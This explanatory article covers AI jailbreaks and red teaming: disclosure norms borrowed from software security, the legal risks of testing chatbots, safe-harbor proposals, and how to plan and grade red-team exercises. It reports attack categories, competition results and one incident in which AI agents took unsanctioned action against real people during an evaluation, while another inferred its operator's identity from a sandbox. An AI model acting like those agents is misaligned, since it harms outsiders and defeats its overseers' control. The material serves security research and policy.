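# Red teaming, jailbreak disclosure and jailbreaking communities

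## Jailbreaks, red teams and the custom of private reporting

A jailbreak is a way of prompting an AI model to produce output that its developer's safeguards are meant to block. Companies employ people to look for jailbreaks, and academics, bounty hunters and hobbyists look for them too. Over about thirty years, people in software security more or less settled that whoever finds a flaw should tell the vendor privately, allow some time for a repair, and then publish. AI companies and researchers have borrowed much of this custom, but it was developed for faulty code and is an awkward fit for jailbreaks.

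Safeguards are the measures a developer uses to prevent misuse. The developer can train the model to decline certain requests, and may also limit access, monitor for patterns of misuse, and add classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that block requests and answers that look harmful. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, layers these defenses because none of them is reliable alone, as it explains in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

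A false positive is a harmless request that a safeguard blocks. For example, a programmer might paste in the code of their own website and ask Claude Fable 5, a model that Anthropic released in June 2026, to look for security holes. An attacker could ask the same thing, in the same words, about someone else's site, so Anthropic set its classifiers to block many such ambiguous requests. The programmer may then get a notice and an answer from a weaker model. A prompt that got Fable 5 to do the job anyway would count as a jailbreak, though a very minor one. Anthropic distinguishes narrow jailbreaks, which unblock one specific behavior, from universal ones, which work across a wide range of harmful requests.

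People often confuse jailbreaking with prompt injection. In a prompt injection, someone other than the user hides instructions in a web page or an e-mail. The model reads them while working for the user, and they cause it to act against the user's interests.

Red teaming means testing a system by acting as an adversary would. In computer security, the term implies that the system's owner has authorized the test. AI researchers use it more loosely. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) include outsiders' tests of released models, with or without the developer's explicit consent, and tests for problems other than security flaws.

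### From secrecy to coordinated disclosure

The argument over publishing security weaknesses is older than computers. The security company Duo's timeline, *History of Vulnerability Disclosure*, starts in 1853 with the locksmith Alfred C. Hobbs, who held that honest discussion of bad locks "must lead to public advantage". Programmers had the same argument from the late 1980s. In 1988 Robert Morris, a Cornell graduate student, released a worm, a program that copies itself from machine to machine, which infected several thousand computers through weaknesses that were already known. The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), part of the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University, was founded the same year. According to CERT/CC's *Why We Wrote This Guide*, its charter made it a central point for identifying and correcting vulnerabilities. It has passed reports between finders and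 vendors ever since.

Early practice favored secrecy. On Zardoz, an exclusive mailing list that began in 1989, cautious members only hinted at new bugs, and others complained that the hints were useless. Advocates of full disclosure instead told everyone at once, on open lists such as Bugtraq and, from 2002, Full Disclosure. Both camps could point to damage. David Litchfield demonstrated attack code for a database flaw at a conference in 2002 and later came to believe that the makers of the Slammer worm had used it as a template. Slammer infected about 75,000 victims within minutes. In 2005, Cisco had a researcher's slides cut out of a conference's printed materials. The security writer Bruce Schneier objected, in a passage that Duo reproduces, that companies able to suppress such findings have no incentive to improve their products.

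Written policies set out the compromise. In 2000 a hacker who went by "rain forest puppy" circulated one that gave vendors five working days to reply to the reporter, but set no such deadline for a fix. In a policy from about the same time, CERT/CC explained that it chose not to simply keep unfixed flaws quiet because other people routinely found and published them anyway, often with working attack code. Microsoft adopted the term "coordinated vulnerability disclosure" in 2010, which let it drop the loaded word "responsible". The vocabulary has never quite settled. In CERT/CC's *What is Vulnerability Coordination?*, "responsible" disclosure means that the reporter sets the timetable, and coordinated disclosure means that reporter and vendor negotiate one, sometimes through a third party. Both involve a private report, a limited embargo on making the flaw public, and then publication.

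In 2007 the researcher Charlie Miller described selling a single flaw for $50,000, and in 2009 he and two colleagues announced "No More Free Bugs" at a conference. Their slogan strengthened the case for bug bounties, programs in which a vendor pays outsiders for reports of flaws within a stated scope.

The best-known deadline belongs to Project Zero, a team that Google set up in 2014 to find unknown flaws in any company's software. For more than a decade before that, Google's researchers had let vendors set the timing. Many fixes took over six months and some never arrived, while evidence grew that attackers were finding the same bugs. Under the policy in Google Project Zero (2019), a vendor has 90 days to release a fix. If it does, the team publishes the details 30 days after the fix. Otherwise, the team publishes on day 90, unless it has granted a 14-day grace period to a vendor that has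 committed to a fix within that time. The team publishes the details of a flaw fixed during the grace period on day 120 at the latest. Vendors get seven days to fix a flaw that attackers are already exploiting. Vendors mostly meet the deadlines. As of July 2025, the team had published 95 of its 2,131 recorded flaws without a patch.

That month the team began announcing that a report exists within about a week of reporting a flaw, while keeping the technical details private (Willis, 2025). The 90-day deadline has not changed. Google Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency* tracker, updated November 3, 2026, lists flaws that the team reported to Apple on October 30 with a deadline of January 28, 2027.

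Two international standards set out vendors' responsibilities. *Information technology — Security techniques — Vulnerability disclosure* (ISO/IEC 29147, 2018) covers how to receive reports and how to tell users about remedies. Its companion, *Information technology — Security techniques — Vulnerability handling processes* (ISO/IEC 30111, 2019), covers the steps in between, in which the vendor investigates a report, decides how urgent it is and repairs the product. The first editions date from 2014 and 2013 respectively.

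### White hats and criminals

A hacker who has the owner's permission, or who follows disclosure rules like these, is a white hat. A criminal hacker may use the same technique on the same flaw, so the difference lies in permission and conduct. The US Justice Department defined good-faith research in 2022, and Longpre and colleagues extend that definition to AI. The researcher's sole purpose must be to test for, investigate or correct a flaw; the work must avoid harm to individuals and the public; and the findings must serve primarily to promote security or safety. Under the department's guidelines, prosecutors should not charge people for such work.

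Some cases fall between the two. In 2010 Andrew Auernheimer and Daniel Spitler found a hole in AT&T's website, wrote a script that collected the e-mail addresses of 120,000 iPad users, and took the story to the press. Auernheimer had drawn attention to a real flaw, but he was sentenced to three and a half years in prison. An appeals court overturned the sentence because prosecutors had brought the case in the wrong place.

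### Why a jailbreak fits the custom badly

Many AI vendors leave jailbreaks out of this system. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, examined the disclosure policies of 264 AI vendors and found that 36% had no reporting channel. Eleven policies mentioned jailbreaks, and only three of those accepted them as flaws to report. By contrast, ten policies accepted prompt injection and four excluded it. These numbers are small, and a company may exclude jailbreaks from its bounty program but take reports through another channel. The reasons vendors give for excluding jailbreaks are mostly accurate descriptions of how a jailbreak differs from a bug.

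A jailbreak can't be traced to a faulty line of code, because a model works by statistical rules that it learned from enormous amounts of data, not rules that an engineer wrote. OpenAI's policy excludes some model problems because they "cannot be fixed directly". A developer can train the model further or train a better classifier, but these measures block only a percentage of attempts. After one report about Fable 5, Anthropic built a classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also stops more harmless coding requests than before. The company thinks it is "probably impossible" to make any model fully robust. The UK government's AI Security Institute found in December 2025 that every system it tested could still be bypassed in some way, according to UKTN's *AI safeguards ‘improving’ but still ‘vulnerable’, report finds* (2025).

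Repairs may still be quick. Google has argued that they need long-term effort across several disciplines. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) dispute this in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, because some methods let a developer block a whole class of jailbreaks from a handful of examples. But a rule like Project Zero's needs a date on which the flaw counts as fixed, and there is no such date when a classifier catches 99% of attempts, and perhaps fewer once people start rewording the prompt.

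The same jailbreak may also work on several vendors' models, and recipients do not by default pass reports on to each other. Researchers who had found such flaws asked the team behind *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) where to report them. Often the answer was several places, each with its own form and expectations. CERT/CC encountered an extreme case when it warned that carefully crafted inputs can fool every classifier (broadly, any program that sorts inputs into categories) trained by gradient descent, the standard way of training neural networks. It was unclear whom to notify, because the people who defined the algorithm had not deployed it in anyone's product and, as CERT/CC points out, it is hard even to find out which products use such a model.

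Results also vary from one attempt to the next because chatbots normally choose their words partly by chance. Five vendors in the study by Piao and colleagues gave poor reproducibility as a reason for excluding AI flaws. With ordinary software, a vendor can usually, at least in principle, verify a flaw by following the reporter's steps. An accurate jailbreak report looks more like a success rate for a particular version of a model under particular settings, so three refusals in a row don't refute it. Developers told Longpre and colleagues that they need to know the model, its version and whether the reporter used it through a website, a programming interface or another company's product. Most reporting systems ask only for the model's name or leave the rest to free text.

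Google gives a different reason, that a jailbreak only "impacts a user's own session". This is true but incomplete, and it probably explains much of why jailbreaks are treated differently from prompt injection, where the user is the victim. A user who jailbreaks a model gets what they asked for, but if that is working malware or help with a weapon, the harm falls on third parties who may never have opened an account. ISO/IEC lists giving users "sufficient information to evaluate risk" as one aim of disclosure. Such information is much less useful when the people at risk are not the users and have no patch to install. Google Project Zero defends its disclosure deadlines partly on the ground that an attacker must do substantial further work to turn a published bug report into a real attack. But some jailbreaks work on the first try, so publishing the prompt gives attackers a working attack.

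Finally, what counts as a flaw depends on what the developer has decided to forbid. Vendors agree that one customer should not be able to read another's data, and the policies that mention such access accept reports of it. They disagree about harmful output, with ten mentions placing it in scope and twelve placing it out of scope. The travel company Skyscanner describes some of the issues it excludes as "acceptable behavior from LLM models", meaning the large language models behind chatbots. The programmer with the website would therefore need a jailbreak for one company's model but not for another's.

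### Differences of degree

Ordinary software has similar problems. What counts as a software flaw also depends on policy. ISO/IEC define a vulnerability as something that violates "an implicit or explicit security policy", and *FLARE-AI* defines an AI flaw in almost the same words. Programmers have always had to deal with bugs that show up once in a thousand runs. The Slammer worm slowed internet traffic even for people who had never used the database software it attacked.

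Software flaws, too, can affect several vendors at once. In 2008 Dan Kaminsky found a weakness in the domain name system, which translates the names of websites into numerical addresses, and worked secretly with the affected vendors until they released patches on the same day. Details leaked onto a blog before he could present them, but the joint repair had worked. Such cases are common enough that *Designing Vultron* (Householder, 2022) sets out a protocol for disclosure among many parties. Some software flaws are also hard to repair. CERT/CC notes that some connected devices need physical replacement, which may never happen. Spectre and Meltdown, two families of flaws in the design of computer processors, took so long to address that Project Zero extended its deadline to 216 days, though it still holds hardware makers to the same policy as everyone else.

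Piao and colleagues make the objection in general terms, arguing that if a command leaks sensitive data, how it does so hardly matters. British officials seem sympathetic. The National Cyber Security Centre and the AI Security Institute have suggested that bounties for bypassing safeguards could help the way disclosure helps ordinary software, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats*. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent clearinghouse modeled on CERT/CC.

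The objection is right about each difference on its own, but it is less persuasive about how often the difficulties arise. Google Project Zero has extended its deadline for ten flaws out of roughly 2,100, and researchers can live with a fixed rule when exceptions are that rare. With jailbreaks, partial repair is the normal outcome, and disputes over whether there is a flaw at all are not unusual. When a vendor declines to issue a patch, Project Zero stops treating the report as a security matter and publishes the technical details. For software, this pushes vendors to assess reports carefully. But most of the policies that mention jailbreaks exclude them, so applying the same rule mechanically would put a prompt for weapons instructions online because a company had ruled such reports out of scope.

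## Permission to test

Before starting, a tester needs to know whether the developer allows the test. A company's own red team has its employer's permission, but an outsider with an ordinary account is usually forbidden to run such tests. The developer's usage policy lists what customers may not do with a model, and the terms of service make that list part of a contract. A customer who jailbreaks the model, even just to see whether its safeguards hold, breaks the contract, and the company may close the account or sue. In early 2024, Longpre and colleagues found that the terms of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and others prohibited much of the research that had uncovered flaws in their models, including jailbreaking.

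Suspension is the more likely penalty. Longpre and colleagues knew of cases in which OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended people doing public-interest research, Midjourney most often. They left out most of the details to keep the researchers anonymous, but one case is public. The artist Reid Southen, a co-author of their paper, investigated the "visual plagiarism problem" of Midjourney's image generator, and the company repeatedly suspended Southen's account without warning or explanation. Suspensions without refunds soon cost a tester hundreds of dollars, and blanket bans on credit cards and e-mail addresses make it hard to open a new account.

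A lawsuit is less likely, but companies have raised the possibility. Midjourney warned in its terms at the time that if a user's deliberate copyright infringement cost it money, "we're going to come find You and collect that money from You". After The New York Times sued OpenAI over copyright, OpenAI argued in court that the newspaper's probing of its model amounted to hacking.

Such risks affect what people choose to study. Some researchers picked milder topics, or text rather than images, and some showed their results only to close contacts. The evidence for this is informal and comes from conversations among the paper's authors and their colleagues. It could understate the effect because it leaves out anyone who gave up before starting, or overstate it because it comes from people who were campaigning for a remedy.

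### The safe harbor proposal

As a remedy, the paper proposed a safe harbor, a promise not to sue or suspend researchers who test in good faith and follow stated rules. Software companies had offered such promises for years, and other scholars had suggested one for research on social media, but the AI version largely comes from this paper. It reviewed seven developers' policies as of early 2024 and found the following.

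| Developer | Protection from legal action | Explains how it enforces its policy | Gives some reason for a block | Has an appeals process |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Security research and academic safety research | Yes | No | Yes |
| Anthropic | Security research only, at its discretion | Yes | No | No |
| Meta | Security and privacy flaws only, at its discretion | No | No | No |
| Cohere | No formal promise, but allows adversarial testing if the tester reports harmful output | No | No | No |
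| Google | None | No | Yes | No |
| Inflection | None | No | Yes | Yes |
| Midjourney | None | No | No | Yes |

According to Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research*, none of the seven companies offered comprehensive protection. OpenAI came closest, but only because it had extended its protection to academic safety research that January, after reading a draft of the paper. Anthropic and Meta kept "final and sole discretion" over whether a researcher had acted in good faith, so their promises offered little protection to anyone whose findings would embarrass them.

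Longpre and colleagues asked companies for two commitments. Under the legal safe harbor, a company would promise not to sue a researcher who follows its disclosure rules. It would treat the research as authorized under anti-hacking law, waive the parts of its terms that forbid it, and, if someone else sued, say publicly that the researcher had acted in good faith. Under the technical safe harbor, the company would make reasonable efforts not to penalize the researcher's account. It would also review research proposals independently, hear appeals, and restore any account it had suspended by mistake. Both commitments would cover research on anything the usage policy forbids a model to produce, not just on traditional security flaws.

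In return, researchers would take on duties close to those in the software rules. They must test only the systems that are in scope, report flaws promptly, and keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days. They may not disrupt the service or look for other people's data. If they come across such data, they must stop, report it at once and delete every copy.

A company can waive only its own legal claims, so it can't stop a prosecutor from bringing charges. In some countries, generating certain content, especially images, is a crime even as a test. Longpre and colleagues therefore wanted governments to issue guidance and, where appropriate, provide their own protections.

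### What companies offer now

The most concrete offer since then comes from HackerOne, a company that runs bug bounty programs for other organizations. In January 2026 it published the Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor, a standard text that its customers can adopt. According to HackerOne (2026), a customer that adopts it recognizes good-faith AI research as authorized, refrains from legal action, grants limited exemptions from restrictive terms of service, and supports the researcher if a third party brings a claim over the authorized work. HackerOne's *Safe Harbor*, a guide for customers, lists attempts to bypass a model's safeguards among the activities covered.

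The guide also recommends that the company not have sole discretion to decide whether someone acted in good faith. If the two sides disagree, they should look to common practice in the field, and the company may not withdraw protection retroactively.

It is hard to tell how many companies have adopted HackerOne's AI safe harbor. HackerOne turns on its older safe harbor, for ordinary software, by default in every new program, but customers have to opt in to the AI version. Neither the announcement nor the guide names a company that has done so. The announcement lists Anthropic, Goldman Sachs and others as organizations that use HackerOne, which readers could mistake for a list of adopters. Testers can identify adopters by the badge that the platform displays on their program pages.

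The badge doesn't change a program's scope, so testers still have to check that the chatbot is included. The text also covers only systems that the adopter owns or controls. An airline could authorize tests of its own booking assistant, but presumably not of the OpenAI or Google model underneath it. The announced promises mostly match the legal half of what Longpre and colleagues proposed. An exemption from the terms of service may remove the grounds for suspending a tester's account, but HackerOne's announcement contains no commitment to leave accounts alone or restore them.

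Large developers mostly prefer to choose their testers. OpenAI vets applicants for a network of outside red teamers and chooses whom to commission for each job, sometimes for as little as five to ten hours a year, according to CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research* (2026). Researchers can apply separately to a program on safety and misuse. Anthropic's disclosure policy covers people who test "for the sole purpose" of finding a reportable vulnerability and do only what is necessary to prove it exists.

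Access programs give researchers clear permission to test, and some include free credits. But the company chooses who takes part and often which questions they study. In 2024, Longpre and colleagues complained that these programs often failed to tell applicants they had been turned down, and that knowing someone at the company seemed to help. A bounty program can also grant permission by contract, but only for testing within its scope.

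### "Authorization" in American law

Safe harbor texts use the word "authorized" because of the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main US law against hacking. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) summarizes the Act as making it unlawful to obtain information by intentionally accessing a computer without authorization or by exceeding authorized access. Companies can sue under the Act, and prosecutors can bring charges. An owner that declares a test authorized in advance largely loses its claim against the tester. Without that declaration, the tester depends on how courts interpret "authorization", which the Act doesn't define.

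In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court read the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act fairly narrowly. A person exceeds authorized access by entering parts of a computer that are closed to them, not by using permitted access for a bad purpose. This helps an ordinary jailbreaker, who logs in to a valid account and types into the text box. On that reading, a jailbreak looks more like a breach of contract than a break-in. But the Court left open whether a contract alone can close off part of a computer.

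A tester whom the company has told to stop is at greater legal risk. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), a company had accessed Facebook through logins that users volunteered. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held that Facebook could still revoke the company's access, and that continuing after a cease-and-desist letter was unauthorized access. A tester who opens a second account after a ban and a lawyer's letter would be in a very similar situation.

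The same court returned to the subject in August 2026. Perplexity, an AI company, makes Comet, a browser with an optional assistant that can shop for users. Before the release, Amazon told Perplexity that it would not authorize such tools in its store. According to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026), Perplexity declined to label the assistant's traffic in a way that would have let Amazon identify and block it. Amazon sued in November 2025 and won a preliminary injunction in March 2026.

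The Ninth Circuit threw out the injunction because Amazon was unlikely to win under the CFAA. The court wrote that it was "the user who 'accessed' Amazon's computers", not Perplexity, as quoted in Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026). It also wrote that the assistant "is a tool, not a person for statutory purposes", a line that the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) quotes too. EFF, a digital rights group, had filed a brief against Amazon's reading of the law.

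ZwillGen's *Web Scraping Digest* (2026) points out that the court looked at who had accessed Amazon's site, not whether the access was authorized. The ruling therefore offers some reassurance to people who write automated jailbreaking tools and give them away, but not to people who run them. If a tester leaves an AI agent to probe a chatbot overnight, the tester is, by the court's logic, the person accessing the chatbot, and it is still unsettled whether that access is authorized.

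The Justice Department's 2022 guidelines on good-faith research restrain prosecutors, but they don't prevent a company from suing. They also may not cover every AI test, because the department wrote them about security flaws, and a chatbot that can be prompted to produce racist jokes doesn't obviously have one. HackerOne has asked the department to clarify the point. Its chief legal and policy officer, Ilona Cohen, told CyberScoop that the policy "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research".

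### The copyright law that turned out not to matter much

Researchers also worried about section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), which forbids getting around technical measures that control access to copyrighted works, including software. The section had hampered security researchers enough that they sought and obtained an exemption. The Copyright Office reconsiders exemptions every three years. In 2023 Jonathan Weiss petitioned for one to cover research into bias in generative AI. The Hacking Policy Council, which advocates for security researchers, and a group of academics then asked the Office to widen the proposed exemption to cover research on "trustworthiness", including discrimination and harmful output.

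The supporters argued that account requirements, rate limits and safeguards all counted as access controls, and that researchers often had to bypass them. Boucher, a trust and safety researcher, wrote a statement for the Council about losing access to a service for doing this kind of work. The opponents, including organizations that license the copy protection on DVDs, replied that the real obstacle was the companies' terms of service, which the Copyright Office has no power to waive.

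The opponents won in October 2024, but the reasoning is more useful to testers than the result. In the U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024), the Register of Copyrights, Shira Perlmutter, accepted that the research probably infringed nobody's copyright. But she found that the researchers' difficulties came from the companies' control over their own online services, and that the research was unlikely to fall under section 1201. She also noticed that the supporters' draft covered circumvention "with the authorization of the owner or operator", which was a flaw because a tester with authorization would not need an exemption.

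The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office* treats the refusal of an exemption as good news. In the Office's view, neither using a jailbreak prompt nor opening a new account after a ban violates section 1201 by itself. A court could disagree, and opening a new account may still be risky under the CFAA. The decision did nothing about account suspensions. Perlmutter suggested that Congress or another agency might be better placed to act, according to Law360's *AI Researchers Lose Bid For DMCA Anti-Hacking Carveout*. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration, which advises on the exemptions, would have supported one for AI research.

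Petitions for the next round were due on August 24, 2026. In *Petition to Renew a Current Exemption Under 17 U.S.C. § 1201*, Blaze and Bellovin (2026) asked the Office to keep the existing exemption for security research. On October 28 the Office announced that the Register intends to recommend renewing every current exemption except one on repairing medical devices. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* (2026) sorts the contested medical device exemption and the requests for new or wider exemptions into ten classes. Supporters have until December 7, 2026 to submit evidence, and opponents have until February 22, 2027. The renewed exemptions will run from October 2027 to October 2030.

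### Britain

The UK's Computer Misuse Act of 1990 makes unauthorized access a crime and gives security researchers no specific defense, though they have long asked for one. As of July 2026 the reform had no date, according to disclose.io's *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter from a project that promotes safe harbors. The proposal under discussion would protect only a small part of professional security testing, and would exclude bug bounty hunting and writing code to prove that a flaw is real. The separate Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which was moving through Parliament that month, deals with network resilience and would not change researchers' liability.

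### Impostors

Developers' serious objection is that anyone can claim to be a researcher, and if the claim were enough to stop a suspension, criminals would make it too.

The reply from Longpre and colleagues is convincing on lawsuits. The protection would depend on what people did, not on who they said they were, and they might have to justify their actions in court afterwards. Someone who used the output for fraud, or published a dangerous prompt without telling the developer, would have no protection, so a real criminal would face the same legal threat as before.

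Suspensions are harder because the company has to decide quickly, so the proposal relies on researchers registering before they test. A researcher would give the company a name, the account's access key, proof of affiliation, the names of colleagues, a timetable and the forbidden topics the work will touch. When monitoring flags an account, staff would look for a matching registration form, and they could suspend the account as they do now if they found none. Otherwise they would check that the institution is recognized, that the flagged prompts fit the plan, and that the researcher has kept to the disclosure rules. A researcher who still loses the account could appeal, ideally to an independent reviewer and with a time limit of perhaps 30 days.

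Universities or nonprofits could also do the vetting themselves and take responsibility for any misuse by the people they approve. Meta has already given researchers access to its social media data through the University of Michigan.

This would probably keep out most impostors, at least those who can't get an institution to vouch for them. Some risk remains because suspension is a safeguard, and a dishonest applicant can make more attempts each day that a company delays it. The greater harm may be to honest outsiders. An independent artist such as Southen might fail the affiliation test, and most hobbyists would. Longpre and colleagues concede that the trade-off between wider access and misuse needs more empirical study.

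### A checklist for one researcher

Imagine a freelance programmer in Leeds who pays for an ordinary subscription to an American company's chatbot. She suspects that it will write convincing scam e-mails if a user rewords the request, and she wants to find out. No university or employer is backing her, and nobody has invited her to test anything.

1. Read the usage policy, the terms of service and the disclosure policy together. Hers forbid attempts to bypass safeguards, and the disclosure policy protects only traditional security research. So far she has no permission.
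2. Find out who owns the system. She uses the developer's own website, so one company can say yes. For a bank's chatbot built on the same model, she would need the bank's permission and possibly the developer's as well.
3. Look for a safe harbor that mentions AI behavior, then check its scope, who judges good faith, and whether it covers suspensions. The company's HackerOne page has the badge for ordinary software but not the one for AI, which doesn't help her.
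4. Ask in writing. She applies to the company's researcher program and gives her account, her dates, her topic and her reasons. She keeps copies, since she may need them later to show good faith. If nobody replies, she still doesn't have permission.
5. Decide what she can afford to lose. She uses the same account for paid work, and a suspension would cost her more than the answer is worth.
6. Rule out anything that is a crime to produce or use. She plans to invent a bank for the e-mails and to send them to no one. No company's promise would protect her from British prosecutors if she tried them on real people.
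7. Settle in advance when to stop. If another customer's data appears, she stops, reports it and deletes her copies. If the company bans her or sends a letter, she doesn't open a new account.

While she waits for a reply, she can download an open-weight model and try her idea on her own computer without risking the account she works with. Longpre and colleagues found that many researchers had turned to Meta's Llama models because nobody can suspend them from a copy they run themselves. The model's license still applies, and a result on one model may not hold for another.

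## Planning and running a red-team exercise

Once testers have permission, they need to decide what to look for. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) recommends starting from the damage and working back to the ways someone could cause it. Suppose an airline hires a red team to test a booking chatbot that can read reservations and issue refunds. If the team starts from known jailbreaks instead, it may spend a week getting the chatbot to swear and never learn whether a stranger can cancel someone else's flight. The paper comes from Microsoft, whose AI red team dates from 2018 and had tested more than 100 products in over 80 operations by October 2024.

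### Harms and adversaries

Microsoft's testers describe every attack using the same five elements: the system, the person they are imitating, that person's methods, the weakness that lets the methods work, and the impact. The harms to test for depend on what the system can do and where people use it. The same language model is much riskier when it summarizes patient records than when it helps with short stories. A small model may be too weak to understand an elaborately disguised request, in which case trying one wastes the team's time.

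Red teamers can also play users who aren't hostile. Microsoft's team has played users in mourning and users who talk about harming themselves, to see how a chatbot answers them. To look for bias, the team asked an image generator for pictures of people at work without specifying anyone's gender, ran each prompt 50 times and labeled the results by hand. Bullwinkel and colleagues think harmful output is probably worse when an ordinary user runs into it by accident than when an attacker extracts it, although most research assumes an attacker.

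If the exercise assumes an attacker, the plan should specify how much skill, time and money the attacker has. Much academic work is on attacks that a program computes from the model's internals. These take a lot of computation and usually require access that commercial systems don't give. In Microsoft's experience simple methods often work just as well, and hand-written jailbreaks circulate on forums far more widely than computed ones. Red teams therefore have good reason to try simple attacks first, but less reason to stop there if a well-funded criminal group would profit from the harm.

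An exercise can go wrong at this stage because a team rarely finds harms it didn't think to list. Benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions, have the same problem because they cover only harms somebody has already described. Microsoft's team wanted to know what a scammer could do with a persuasive model, so it jailbroke one, connected it to speech recognition and synthesis software, and produced a working demonstration of an automated voice scam.

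### The model or the whole application

A team can test the bare model or the finished application with its tools, data and filters. Results for the bare model are relevant to every product that uses it, and they show what an attacker would get if the filters failed. In April 2026, SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 with the biological content filters switched off, according to OpenAI's system card (the testing report a developer publishes with a model).

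Attackers, however, have to deal with the application. In one of Microsoft's tests, a video-processing product used an outdated component that let a malicious file reach internal resources. The flaw was unrelated to jailbreaking, and a team that only chatted with the model would have missed it.

The opposite mistake is to treat every model failure as a product failure. Experts who attacked GPT-5.5's biological safeguards got the model itself to fail, but a classifier caught the high-priority jailbreaks. Testing only the bare model would have made the product look worse than it was, while testing only the application would have shown that the jailbreaks were blocked but not how much that depended on the classifier.

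Testers can avoid both mistakes if the developer lets them examine the system's parts separately. In an earlier project on biological misuse, OpenAI gave the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) prototypes of its safeguards, models with certain guardrails removed, its internal policy guidance and the written reasoning of its monitoring models. It also switched off some defenses so that the testers could probe the others. Ordinary attackers have no such access, so a quick success with it overstates what they could do. But the developer learns which layers are weak before attackers find the weaknesses themselves.

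### Rules of engagement

The rules of engagement are the written terms of the test. They specify the systems and accounts in scope, the dates, the prohibited methods, the person to call if something breaks, and who may keep any dangerous output. Most of these terms come straight from ordinary security testing.

AI agents, models that act through software tools, need more than written terms because an agent can leave the agreed scope on its own. In 2026 UK AISI disclosed that during a routine cybersecurity evaluation, AI agents had taken sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organizations. One of the models was Mythos 5, a version of Fable 5 with some safeguards lifted. In another experiment, an agent running in a sandbox, a sealed-off test environment, identified the institute by name and inferred the identity of one of its human operators. UK AISI has since changed the security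 of its test environment.

A team can reduce the danger by simulating the tools, so that a successful attack moves no real money and deletes no real files. Simulation makes the exercise less realistic, though, since a simulated airline probably won't contain the forgotten old component that would cause the real one to fail.

The rules should protect the testers too. Red teamers may see far more disturbing material than most people do, and Bullwinkel and colleagues recommend that teams let them step away when they need to and offer them mental health support. They give no figures on how often testers are harmed. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the company's contracts with crowd-work platforms include wellness standards for the workers. People who enter a public contest from home probably have no such protection.

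### Experts, crowds and automated attackers

Experts are scarce, but a few hours of their time can be enough to find a serious flaw. In spring 2026, UK AISI tested GPT-5.5's cybersecurity safeguards and found a universal jailbreak after about six hours of expert work. By OpenAI's account, it produced forbidden content for every malicious cyber query the company had supplied, including in longer sessions where the model worked as an agent. Experts can also judge whether an answer would actually help an attacker. But a small team may share the same blind spots, and if it finds no flaws, that is only weak evidence that none exist.

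A crowd of attackers brings more variety to a red-team exercise. From March 8 to April 6, 2025, the security company Gray Swan ran a public competition sponsored by UK AISI and several large developers. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports that almost 2,000 participants competed for $171,800 in prizes by attacking agents built on 22 models in 44 simulated scenarios. They made about 1.8 million attempts, and over 62,000 of these made an agent break its rules. Every model failed repeatedly on every type of behavior the organizers targeted.

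Participants could attack an agent directly in the chat or through prompt injection. Direct attacks succeeded in 5.7% of sessions on average, and prompt injections in 27.1%. Attacks that worked on the more robust models also tended to work on the weaker ones, which a company testing only its own model could not have discovered.

Gray Swan now holds such competitions regularly. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists six rounds between late 2025 and August 2026, all on prompt injections that try to cause irreversible harm, such as deleting data or sending money. Participants tend to attempt what the prizes reward, though. The 2025 contest paid partly for the number and speed of successful attacks, so its total presumably includes many repeats of the easiest ones.

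Automated attackers can run large numbers of tests. Microsoft's free tool PyRIT runs known attack strategies, varies the prompts and scores the answers, and it can repeat a test often enough to estimate how frequently a failure occurs. Automation can also produce new attacks. In February 2026 UK AISI introduced a technique that generates universal jailbreaks against well-defended systems. However, criminals can run the same kind of tool. Automated tests also produce more output than people can read, so other AI models have to do much of the grading.

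The airline could reasonably start with an automated run of known attacks, because this costs little and it would be embarrassing if any of them worked. After that, a couple of people who understand refund fraud would probably be more useful than a large group of testers.

### Recording and grading

A team needs to log every attempt, including failures, because the success rate can't be calculated without them. It also needs to record the exact version of the model and its safeguards. The 62,000 successes in Gray Swan's competition were about 3.4% of attempts, but the organizers reported 12.7% because they counted user sessions, and one session could contain several attempts. Both figures are correct, but comparing either with another contest's figure that was counted the other way would be misleading. The team should also record dates, because practice can affect results. The organizers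 added OpenAI's o3 model late, when participants had already had weeks of practice, and they warn that this may have inflated its failure rate.

The team should also write down what counts as a success before it starts. For Fable 5, Anthropic gave testers specific tasks, such as exploiting a known vulnerability or writing ransomware. It chose tasks that somewhat weaker models could usually complete, so when a tester failed, the cause was probably the safeguards rather than the model's lack of skill.

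Unqualified graders can make the results of an otherwise careful exercise unreliable. According to Bullwinkel and colleagues, a language model can reliably spot hate speech or explicit sexual content, but it is less reliable in medicine, cybersecurity or weapons, where only specialists can judge the answer accurately. A lay grader may likewise mistake fluent nonsense about chemistry for a dangerous success, or mark a terse answer as harmless when it would help an expert.

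In the 2025 competition, automated judges made the first decision and experts from the UK and US institutes heard appeals. This seems fair to the participants, but it probably corrects only the cases where a successful attack was judged a failure, because nobody has a reason to appeal a success. The organizers later applied a stricter automated judge before choosing which attacks to reuse.

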